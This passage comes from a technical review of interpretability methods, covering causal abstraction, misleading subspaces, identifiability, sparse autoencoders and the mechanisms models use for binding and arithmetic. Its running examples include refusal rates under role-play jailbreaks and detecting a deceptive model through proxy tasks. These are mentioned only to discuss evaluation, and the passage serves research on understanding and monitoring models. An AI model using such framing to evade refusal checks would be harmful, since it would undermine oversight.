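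At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the new map multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the rotation from ordinary DAS. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the rotation may have found a parasite there too, but they leave this open.

### The carry in Llama

Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so that map is unlikely to mislead a researcher. The carry in two-digit addition is a more serious case because it is a plausible variable, and rotations had failed to isolate it in Llama-3.1 8B. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on 34,400 pairs of two-digit sums and tested it on 1,000 more. It controlled the carry far better than a one-dimensional rotation did, so by the standard of IIA they had found the carry variable.

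They then examined the plane formed by the map's two coordinates at layer 20, where the map worked best. They moved test prompts to points across this plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but moving prompts along the other diagonal added 10 to the answer or subtracted 10 from it. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on genuine agreement between a subject's number and its verb. In that case, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

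As another control, they trained maps in which the carry changed the answer by an amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. A carry that adds 3, for example, makes no arithmetical sense, but every one of these maps reached at least 96.6%. Success with 10 was therefore almost bound to happen, so it is weak evidence that Llama has a carry variable. Llama could still have one, because a flexible map could also produce these results from a genuine carry.

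They also removed the two-dimensional subspace from the activations at that layer and let the model finish:

| Condition | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 99.1% |
| Without the subspace found by the map | 98.8% |
| Without a random two-dimensional subspace (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The subspace can control the answer, but Llama adds almost as well without it. Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence that the model does not normally use the subspace. The evidence is not conclusive, they note, because Llama might use the subspace in normal runs and fall back on another route when it is removed (the hydra effect). The loss of 0.3 points is also slightly larger than the variation between random subspaces, so the subspace may contribute slightly to addition.

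The definition of a parasite is also open to dispute, because it requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, which Sutter and colleagues say is hard to define. Gender and number are clearly unrelated, given what they mean. But a carry should add 10, so the argument against this subspace depends on the geometry, the control with other amounts and the ablation. Together these are good evidence against it, but Llama could still represent a carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

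### Checks, and what can get past them

Removing the disconnected part requires only the model's weights and suits an MLP layer, because a single matrix maps the layer's hidden values to its output. It can miss a misleading direction that has no disconnected part. For example, if a model uses gender to choose pronouns and number to choose verb forms, it uses both directions, so there is nothing to remove.

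*Swapping the whole component* showed that the MLP direction in GPT-2 did not reflect the model's computation. It would also provide evidence against the gender parasite, because the activation for "woman" produces a singular verb. It does not help test the carry, because copying the whole vector late in the network copies the source's entire answer.

Checking the range of patched activations can reveal a dormant direction, but it misses a patch that moves an activation to where those of other prompts naturally lie, as when the activation for "man" moved to the place of the one for "women". Grant and colleagues also recommend repeating interventions in different contexts, though nobody can try every context. Their penalty might prevent the gender parasite, because the natural activations for singular feminine subjects all lead to singular verbs. Sutter and colleagues do not report trying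 this penalty.

*Mapping the plane* shows whether prompts already lie in the regions that produce their outputs. The map is easy to read in two dimensions but much harder in twenty. Perpendicular directions are only one sign of a parasite, and the theorem allows the two directions to overlap.

Ablation can miss a component that the model uses if other components can compensate for its removal. It can also test only behaviour that the model already has, so Sutter and colleagues could not apply it to gender and verb number.

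Researchers can test whether a mapping is too flexible for its success to mean much by trying a variable with an absurd effect, such as a carry that adds 3 instead of 1. Even if the absurd version fails, the sensible one could still pass without reflecting the model's computation, since the model may lack a direction that adds 3.

A false mapping can also pass a test on new words. Sutter and colleagues had Llama classify the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative, then tested it on sentences whose nouns and adjectives were not in the training data. Swapping between topics still made the label predicted by the new topic 37 times more likely relative to the other label, even though the adjectives had not changed. Llama evidently separates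 food from entertainment for the new nouns too, so the false variable, which relied on that distinction, still predicted the effect of the swaps.

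## What evidence singles out one set of variables

The false topic variable in Llama passed its test because the test included no sentence that would distinguish it from a real one. Joshi and colleagues, in their position paper on interpretability claims, argue that this problem is common, and that papers report one explanation as *the* mechanism when several fit the evidence. They want researchers to state, for each claim, which quantity it is about, which interventions support it and which alternative explanations remain.

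### Three levels of causal evidence

They start from a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed for causal questions, and illustrate it with refusal.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
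| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal on this run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

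Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. A probe might predict refusal from a layer that does not cause it, because an earlier layer encodes how harmful the request is and affects both the probed layer and the refusal. Intervening on the probed layer can test whether it affects refusal. But if the intervention changes the refusal rate, it shows only that the layer is *sufficient* to shift the output. Other components might have the same effect, and the model might refuse just as often without this one.

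The counterfactual level is harder to apply to a neural network. In Pearl's account, one first infers the background conditions behind the observed event, then makes the change, then works out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching performs only the middle step, so most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional. This seems too strict for claims about activations. A network's weights are known, so rerunning the same prompt with the same random seed and changing one activation vector keeps the background conditions fixed. The rerun shows exactly what the model would have written if that vector had been different. Working out what it would have written if it had *regarded the request as harmful* also requires knowing which vector corresponds to that judgement, which is still in dispute.

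### Estimands, equivalence classes and transport

An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly. "Does this layer matter for refusal?" might refer to the accuracy of a probe, or to the average change in the refusal rate after an intervention. These two kinds of estimand can support different conclusions. In Olmo, a probe could partly read the carry, but moving activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving them at random.

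An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which belong to the same class for someone who can only look at them and weigh them, but not for someone who has a magnet. A quantity is *identifiable* if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value. Often the evidence settles which class is right but not which hypothesis within it, and researchers then say the answer is identifiable "up to" the differences inside the class.

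*Transportability* concerns the conditions under which an effect found in one population holds in another. Here the populations are sets of prompts. Suppose that an intervention makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests when they are phrased directly and 30% when they are framed as role-play. A test set with 80% direct requests would give a refusal rate of 78%. If only 20% of the requests in deployment are direct, the rate there is 42%. One can work this out in advance with

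$$P^*(\text{refuse} \mid do(h)) = \sum_t P(\text{refuse} \mid do(h), t)\; P^*(t)$$

where $do(h)$ is the intervention, $t$ is the type of request and the star marks the new population. The formula needs two things to be true. The effect within each type must be the same in both places, and the test must have covered every type that occurs in deployment. A new jailbreak that belongs to neither type breaks the second condition, and no reweighting of the old results will say what happens. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted these tools.

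### A survey of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot survey of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026 to see how closely the wording of claims follows the evidence. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation under human oversight. For each claim, it recorded the level that the method can establish and the level that the wording implies. A claim has a gap if its wording implies a higher level than the method can establish.

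| Gap between wording and method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. In a typical one-level gap, a paper describes a patching result as "the circuit", and in a typical two-level gap, it describes a probing result with "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the gaps.

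Seven language models, one of them Opus 4.5 again, then used a fixed prompt to rate all the claims. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 beforehand, so agreement on wording fell short. All seven models agreed on whether there was a gap for only 47.8% of claims. DeepSeek V3 found gaps in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%. Opus 4.5 found them in 41.9%, well below its rate in the original session. A limited human check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

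The measured gap between claim and evidence depends heavily on what "encodes" means. The survey's codebook classifies it as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist for researchers in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" under association. A probing paper that uses "encodes" therefore has a gap of two levels under the codebook and none under the checklist. Interchange interventions are also classified differently, as interventional in the codebook and counterfactual in the checklist. Joshi and colleagues report that the rate falls to 47.0% if they excuse gaps that rest only on "the" or on a conventional verb. They warn against citing the survey as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. I would not put much weight on any single percentage either, but a vocabulary that seven annotators disagree about this often, even with the same codebook, is poorly suited to stating causal claims.

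### Why reconstruction does not settle the variables

More careful wording would make the alternatives visible without removing any of them. *Causal representation learning*, a field that mostly grew up outside language modelling, studies which evidence would remove them. It assumes that hidden variables $c$ produce the data $x$ through an unknown function,

$$x = g(c)$$

and asks when a method is guaranteed to recover $c$ from the data, up to order and scale. Suppose that the data are product reviews and $c$ contains each review's sentiment and formality. Nothing in the reviews determines which variable should come first, or whether sentiment should run from −1 to 1 or from −10 to 10, so nobody expects a method to recover those details.

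An autoencoder has an encoder $r$, which turns an activation $z$ into a list of coordinates, and a decoder $q$, which turns the coordinates back into an activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - q(r(z)) \rVert^2$$

If we apply any rotation $R$ after the encoder and undo it before the decoder, the output is $q(R^{-1}R\,r(z)) = q(r(z))$, so the error on each input is unchanged.

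With two variables, one can check this by hand. Let $s$ be sentiment and $f$ formality, and rotate them by 45 degrees to get

$$u = \frac{s+f}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{f-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A review with sentiment $s = 3$ and formality $f = 1$ has rotated coordinates $u = 2.83$ and $v = -1.41$. Since $s = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, the rotated coordinates determine $s$ and $f$ exactly, so they reconstruct every activation as well as the true variables do. But raising $u$ by 1 with $v$ fixed raises both $s$ and $f$ by 0.71, so anyone who labelled $u$ "sentiment" and used it for steering would change formality too.

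More data of the same kind would not break the tie, since it holds for each review separately. Sparse autoencoders also penalise having many active features, and this penalty can break such exact ties. But Joshi and colleagues point out that different sparse solutions can score about equally well, so a low loss does not show that a method has found the right one.

### Pairs of texts in which little changes

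Comparing *pairs* of reviews does break the tie, provided that they differ in the right way.

| What differs between the two reviews | Change in $(s, f)$ | Change in $(u, v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only, by 2 | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Formality only, by 2 | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Both, by 2 | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) |

If the data contain pairs like those in the top two rows, each of those pairs differs in one true variable but in two rotated ones. A method that minimizes the number of changed variables will therefore choose the true variables. If every pair is like the one in the bottom row, the same method will choose $u$, a blend of sentiment and formality.

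Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, turn this preference into a training method. (Shruti Joshi is the first author of both this paper and the position paper.) A sparse shift autoencoder receives $\delta$, the difference between a model's activations on two texts, and has to reconstruct it from a short list of concept changes:

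$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta)) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta) \rVert_0 \le \beta$$

The expression $\lVert r(\delta) \rVert_0$ counts the concepts that change, and $\beta$ caps their average number. Nobody has to label the concepts or say which ones changed. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ equals the true average, the solution recovers the changes up to order and scale, under four assumptions:

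- The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
- Concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- The changes in the data, taken together, span every direction in the space of varying concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

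With two concepts, the last assumption requires each to change alone in some pairs. With three, it is enough for some pairs to change concepts 1 and 2, some to change 2 and 3, and some to change 1 and 3, so no concept has to change alone. The continuity requirement rules out coincidences, such as two concepts that always change by exactly the same amount and so look like one.

I doubt that language models meet all of these conditions. A change from English to French has no obvious range of sizes, though the proof can also use a weaker, more technical condition. I am more worried about the limit on the number of concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest sampling two texts at random, but two random sentences from an encyclopedia differ in topic, length, tense and much else. Over many pairs, the number of varying concepts could exceed the few thousand dimensions of the activation. The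 theorem also covers a slightly different procedure from the one they ran. It assumes that the number of varying concepts is known and that changes are counted exactly, whereas they used as many coordinates as the activation has and replaced the count with a sum of absolute values.

The method was tested on the last layer of Gemma-2 2B using the mean correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the learned coordinates match the concept labels up to order and scale. The middle column below gives the score of the best ordinary sparse autoencoder tested, and the probe used the labels.

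| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Words, English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Questions that invite false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method's large gain is on artificial word pairs with two correlated concepts, only one of which changes at a time, which is the case the theory was built for. On refusal, the gain is 0.01, with a reported spread of 0.04. The method's steering vectors for French, learned from words for occupations, also transferred to words for household objects better than those from ordinary autoencoders did. This test changed the vocabulary but kept the same task.

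When Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts, the coordinates matched the labels substantially less well, but steering became more accurate. This result does not fit the argument well, because if steering worked by virtue of the autoencoder identifying the concepts, it should have become less accurate too.

The guarantee is also not enough to establish a causal abstraction, because it covers only the concepts that vary in the text. The position paper acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't show whether the model computes with a recovered concept, and that testing this requires an intervention.

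### Concepts that change what the model does

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's behaviour to search for its variables. Its example is a hypothetical model that reads a short biography and says whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model tends to say yes for lawyers and no for painters, while for accountants and other middle earners it says yes more often if the person is a man. This gives four classes of behaviour: high earners, middle-earning men, middle-earning women and low earners. A biography moves from the class of middle-earning men to that of middle-earning women only if the gender changes, so gender is the *causal differentiating concept* for this pair of classes. For high and low earners, the concept is occupation.

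The method of Goyal and colleagues learns a few coordinates from the activations. These coordinates must predict the class of behaviour, and for every two classes, some pair of examples must differ in only one coordinate. Goyal and colleagues prove that this recovers the true concepts, up to order and scale, if the log-odds of each class are linear in the concepts and every concept is the one that differs between some pair of classes.

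The second assumption can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a model refuses requests that are both harmful and phrased directly, and complies with all others. It would then accept a request it had refused if someone made the request harmless or presented it as part of a story. The definition requires that no other concept can produce the same change, so neither harmfulness nor phrasing qualifies, even though both cause refusal. Splitting compliance into finer classes would make the assumption true only if the model's probability of refusing differed between the harmless requests and the ones presented as stories.

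Goyal and colleagues tested the method on artificial data that they constructed to satisfy the assumption. It recovered two linearly mixed factors with a mean correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder. Its advantage was smaller with three factors and the hardest mixing function, where it scored 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the autoencoder and 0.86 for an autoencoder that also had to predict behaviour. They then applied the method to refusal in Llama-3.1 8B, dividing prompts into three classes by how likely the model was to refuse. They acknowledge that the true factors for refusal are unknown and that nobody can verify the assumption in this case.

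### Environments in which something stays the same

Besides paired texts, data from several sources can provide added evidence. Suppose that sentiment and formality are independent, and each has a variance of 1 in reviews from one website. On a second website, opinions are more extreme, so the variance of sentiment is 4, but formality is unchanged. In the rotated coordinates, the variances of $u$ and $v$ both rise from 1 to 2.5. Formality is the only coordinate whose variance is the same on both sites, so a method that looks for a coordinate with constant variance will find it. The other coordinate might still be a mixture, and isolating sentiment requires a third source in which only formality differs.

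Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that most methods in the field take groups of observations that share something about the hidden variables and look for coordinates that preserve what is shared. In paired data, some variables have the same value in both members of a pair. Across environments, or before and after an intervention on one hidden variable, some variables have the same distribution. Yao and colleagues show that 31 earlier identification results are special cases of this principle. They also find that methods which assume interventions need only the invariance an intervention produces, which can also come from a difference that is not a causal intervention.

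Prompts for language models are easy to group, which helps. A researcher can ask about the same city in ten formats, or state the same sum in English and French. But with minor exceptions, the researcher must already know which prompts share which variables, and the shared variables must be specific enough that mixing in anything else would break the invariance. The theory also assumes that the hidden variables produce the observations through a smooth, invertible function. Text is discrete, so this assumption could at best hold for activations, and it fails there too if a model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

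The principle also reveals less about causes than the field's name suggests. Yao and colleagues separate finding variables from finding how they affect one another, which needs further causal assumptions. The reasoning can also be circular. If researchers find a variable by looking for something that stays the same across ten formats, they can't then present its sameness across those formats as a discovery about the model. They could test whether it also stays the same in an eleventh format.

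### Counting the explanations that fit

Most studies stop after finding one explanation, so they cannot show how many others would have passed the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks small enough for a computer to test every candidate explanation. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by computing whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or by computing whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

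*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* finds more than one answer at every stage:

- Many circuits reproduce the network's output without error.
- A single circuit allows several interpretations, in which its neurons stand for different logical operations.
- Both of the candidate algorithms tested on the XOR network reach an IIA of 100%.
- One algorithm can reach 100% in several different places.

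These experiments search only groups of neurons, so the flexible maps behind the theorem of Sutter and colleagues cannot explain the results. A possible explanation is that XOR has only four inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source, so an algorithm has few chances to fail. A language model can be tested on vastly more prompts, and each new kind of prompt could eliminate some candidates, but there are also vastly more candidates.

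Some of the four findings are more troubling than others. If researchers find the same variable in two places, the network may have computed it in one layer and passed it to the next, in which case both locations are correct. Two algorithms with different intermediate variables are harder to reconcile, because they imply different effects on the network's behavior when one of those variables is changed.

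Nobody can list every candidate set of variables in a large model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Features also differed between seeds across three language models, two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations depended more on the seed than the older kind, which penalises the total amount of activation.

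Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. That seems right, but the 70% of features that differ between seeds are not necessarily artefacts. If a layer has more real features than an autoencoder has room for, two autoencoders could each find different real ones. Agreement between seeds also does not show that the model uses a feature, since two runs can share the same bias.

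Researchers can check how they interpret features by applying the same methods to networks with random weights. They often have a language model write a description of each feature, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text. The position paper cites work by Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025), who applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, as evidence that such scores can be high even for random structure. An untrained transformer still receives a different vector for each token, so a feature could respond to one particular word. The description "active on the word *river*" would then be accurate without describing anything the network had learned.

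### Is success on proxy tasks enough?

Perhaps researchers should not require uniqueness, given how hard it is to obtain. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), whose view Joshi and colleagues summarise, propose that researchers choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, such as catching a deceptive model, and judge a method by its results on those tasks. Whether the method's features are the model's own would then matter only if it affected the results. This standard is appealing after the random-network result, because measures such as reconstruction error and description scores can look good when a method has learned nothing useful about a model.

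Joshi and colleagues reply that the proposal still assumes identifiability, which it was meant to avoid. They argue that success on a proxy matters only if it carries over to the real goal. The proxy must therefore rule out explanations of the success that would fail on the goal, and identifiability is about ruling out such alternatives. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which did well on their training distribution but failed on others.

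The reply is correct that a proxy result needs an argument for why it should carry over. But that argument can work without singling out one set of variables, as long as all the explanations that fit the evidence make the same prediction about the new case. For example, someone monitoring a model for dropped carries doesn't need to know whether the monitor reads the carry itself or a blend of the carry and the last digit, if every candidate would flag the same sums. The position paper allows for this when it matches tasks to the precision they need. Knowing the variables up to an invertible linear remix is enough to classify prompts into two groups, so even the rotated coordinates $u$ and $v$ would do. Steering requires the right subspace for a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variables.

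The pragmatic view also has a weakness, because a proxy task covers only the prompts someone thought to include, and the failures that matter most for safety are likely to come from other prompts. In the transport example, a test set of only direct requests would show a 90% refusal rate and miss the 30% rate under role-play. One way to find the missing type of prompt before deployment is to ask what else could explain a good result.

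Joshi and colleagues claim that identifiability would make such failures predictable, because each theorem states which assumption to check. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this by predicting failures in advance, and in the refusal study by Goyal and colleagues, nobody could check the relevant assumption. For now, researchers will learn more about whether a variable holds in a new format by testing it there than from a proof whose premises are uncertain. The theory is more immediately useful for choosing test prompts that separate concepts that had always changed together.

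## Whether a task is solved by one mechanism or several

Testing prompts on which two candidate variables predict different outputs may show that each candidate is correct on some of them. A network can follow one high-level model on some prompts and another on the rest, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) averaged over all the prompts doesn't show this.

Suppose a researcher takes ten prompts and swaps a component's value between each pair, in both directions. In 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80%, both swaps give the answer that the high-level model predicts. If the nine failures form a chain, in which each prompt fails only with its neighbours, the high-level model is slightly wrong everywhere, and the largest group of prompts that all work with one another has five members. The nine failures could also all involve the same prompt, in which case the high-level model is exactly right for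 the other nine and only the tenth needs a different explanation.

### Sorting prompts by which swaps succeed

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) already treated prompts as points in a graph. It joined two points if the swaps between them succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every pair was joined. One failed swap is enough to keep a prompt out of such a group, which makes the method brittle. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn the idea into a procedure with four steps:

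1. Keep only the prompts that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for a variable, for instance with DAS.
3. Swap between all pairs of prompts, join those that work both ways, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. Remove that group and search again. Whatever remains at the end forms the last group.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new prompt belongs to, using either labels that a person supplies or features from a sparse autoencoder.

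Their clearest example is a GPT-2 Small that they trained on a logic task. The network sees six tokens and has to compute

$$y = (a \wedge b) \vee c$$

where $a$ and $b$ each say that a certain pair of tokens differs, and $c$ says that a third pair matches. Each is true half the time. Li and colleagues deliberately began with a high-level model that had no intermediate variables, only the answer $y$. DAS found a location partway through the network where swapping "$y$" worked 78% of the time.

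The grouping split the prompts almost entirely by the value of $a \wedge b$, which suggests that the location holds $c$ alone. One can check what score this would produce. After a swap, the network would combine the base prompt's $a \wedge b$ with the source prompt's $c$:

| $a \wedge b$ in base | $a \wedge b$ in source | Share of pairs | Predicted answer | Answer if the location holds $c$ | Agreement |
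|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 56.25% | Source's $c$ | Source's $c$ | 100% |
| False | True | 18.75% | True | Source's $c$ | 50% |
| True | False | 18.75% | Source's $c$ | True | 50% |
| True | True | 6.25% | True | True | 100% |

The total is 81%, close to the 78% that DAS reached. So the middling score came from a location that holds one definite variable, which the researchers had misidentified.

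Li and colleagues then added $a \wedge b$ to the high-level model and searched for it. They found one location where it fitted almost perfectly and an earlier one where it fitted only partly. When they grouped the prompts by the results of swaps at the earlier location, $a$ was false throughout one group, which suggested that $a$ was the next missing variable. The high-level model had started with only an answer, and after two rounds it also included $a$, $b$, $c$ and $a \wedge b$.

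They conclude that the network does not use the equivalent formula $(a \vee c) \wedge (b \vee c)$. Searching for that formula's variables, such as $a \vee c$, would test this conclusion more directly. Of their three tasks, this is the only one where the grouping led to a new high-level model. In the other two, the higher scores come from applying the old model to fewer prompts.

### Giving each prompt its own model

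A year earlier, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, started with several candidate models instead of one. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, $X + Y + Z$, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately, and at layer 11 it could find only the total. Between those layers, the partial sum $X + Y$ fitted better than $Y + Z$ or $X + Z$, but none of them fitted well. The advantage of $X + Y$ makes sense, because when the network processes $Y$ it can attend to $X$ but not to $Z$, which comes later.

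Their combined model assigns each input to one of the candidates. For example, it might describe the network as adding $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is small, and $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is larger. Inputs that no candidate fits go to a trivial model whose only variable is the final answer. This model fits every input but doesn't explain how the network reaches the answer. A combination therefore has separate scores for faithfulness, measured by IIA, and *strength*, the share of inputs that it assigns to nontrivial models.

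On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs at an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. One combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, the single models covered every input, so combining them could not increase coverage.

Some of this gain is guaranteed, because the procedure first picks the model that covers the most inputs and then tries the others on the remaining inputs, so a combination can't cover less than its best member. A useful check would be to add an absurd model and measure how much coverage rises. The procedure also assigns inputs one at a time, so it may produce a list of 48 expressions with nothing in common. Li and colleagues' classifier is an improvement here, because it has to predict the group of a prompt that wasn't used to form the groups.

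### Three ways to find what Tim loves

Neither method allows for a network that uses several mechanisms on the *same* prompt. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports such a case. A prompt lists pairs of linked items, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and ends with a question about what Tim loves. Earlier work had found that models store the position of the relevant pair, here the fourth, and then fetch the item at that position. Most of that evidence came from lists of two or three pairs.

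In the new experiments, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source prompt that separates position from two alternatives: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the vector at its final token into the first prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer.

| What the vector holds | Answer to the base prompt after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair, which is second (positional) | Jam |
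| The name in the question, Ann (lexical) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer, pie (reflexive) | Pie |

When the list had 20 groups of items, Gemma-2 2B followed position near the start and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the predicted position, which suggests that the positional information there was approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise.

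The reflexive mechanism dominated when the requested item came first in its group, and the lexical one when it came last. A transformer processes each token without access to later ones, so in "Tim loves tea" it cannot attach "tea" to the "Tim" token. To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs another way to get back to "Tim", and for this it relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism.

"Pie" was also the correct answer to the source prompt, so the swap might have copied the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used source prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the base prompt. After a swap at the same layer, the model did not answer "cod", as one would expect if the vector held a pointer to an item that was not in the base prompt. One layer later, after the model had retrieved the item, the swap produced "cod".

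They then wrote all three mechanisms into one high-level model, which gives the item in group $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest for middle positions. The other two terms each add weight to a single group, by an amount that depends on where that group is. On held-out combinations of the three groups, this model's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the bell curve alone, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for. The older account, which puts all the probability on the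 item at the exact position, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability.

These scores compare averages over 150 swaps for each combination, and an average could look like a mixture even if Gemma used only one mechanism on each prompt. But when the lexical and positional groups were close together, the lexical signal grew stronger and the positional one weaker. This interaction is easier to explain if both mechanisms are active at once.

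The pattern held on two tasks in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested two of the models on eight more tasks. When they added 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Li and colleagues used a ten-group version of this task for their second test. Only 24% of prompt pairs worked in both directions under the positional model. Without being told about positions, the procedure found a group consisting mostly of prompts that asked about the first three positions or the last one. Using those positions as a rule to select new prompts gave an IIA of 90%, and using a classifier based on autoencoder features gave 98%. The grouping showed where the positional model fails, but only the prompts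 that separate the three mechanisms showed what the language model does in those cases.

### Addition as a bag of heuristics

In 2024, the best-known evidence that models use many mechanisms for one task came from arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers produce the answer. When they replaced the activation of every component outside the circuit with its average, the correct answer kept 96% of its score relative to the top answer, on a scale where 100% is the intact model and 0% is the model with every component averaged.

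About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late MLP layers were enough to keep the score high. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an operand falling in a certain range. Each neuron promotes many wrong answers along with the right one, but more neurons promote the right answer than any other. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise sums.

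The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into heuristic types, counting a neuron as a match if its most active prompts overlapped sufficiently with those of the type. They had defined the types by examining the neurons, so the figure is stronger evidence that the list is broad enough to describe the neurons than that the neurons work independently. A neuron that responds to odd results might be an isolated rule of thumb or part of an organised procedure for adding.

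### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a procedure in Llama-3.1 8B. They gave it plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" They conclude that Llama answers this question by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle in which language models arrange the months.

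Llama's errors suggest that it does not rely on a circular mechanism alone. It answered every months question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those that wrapped round to a new year. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as the step between any other two consecutive months, so a purely circular mechanism should not produce this gap.

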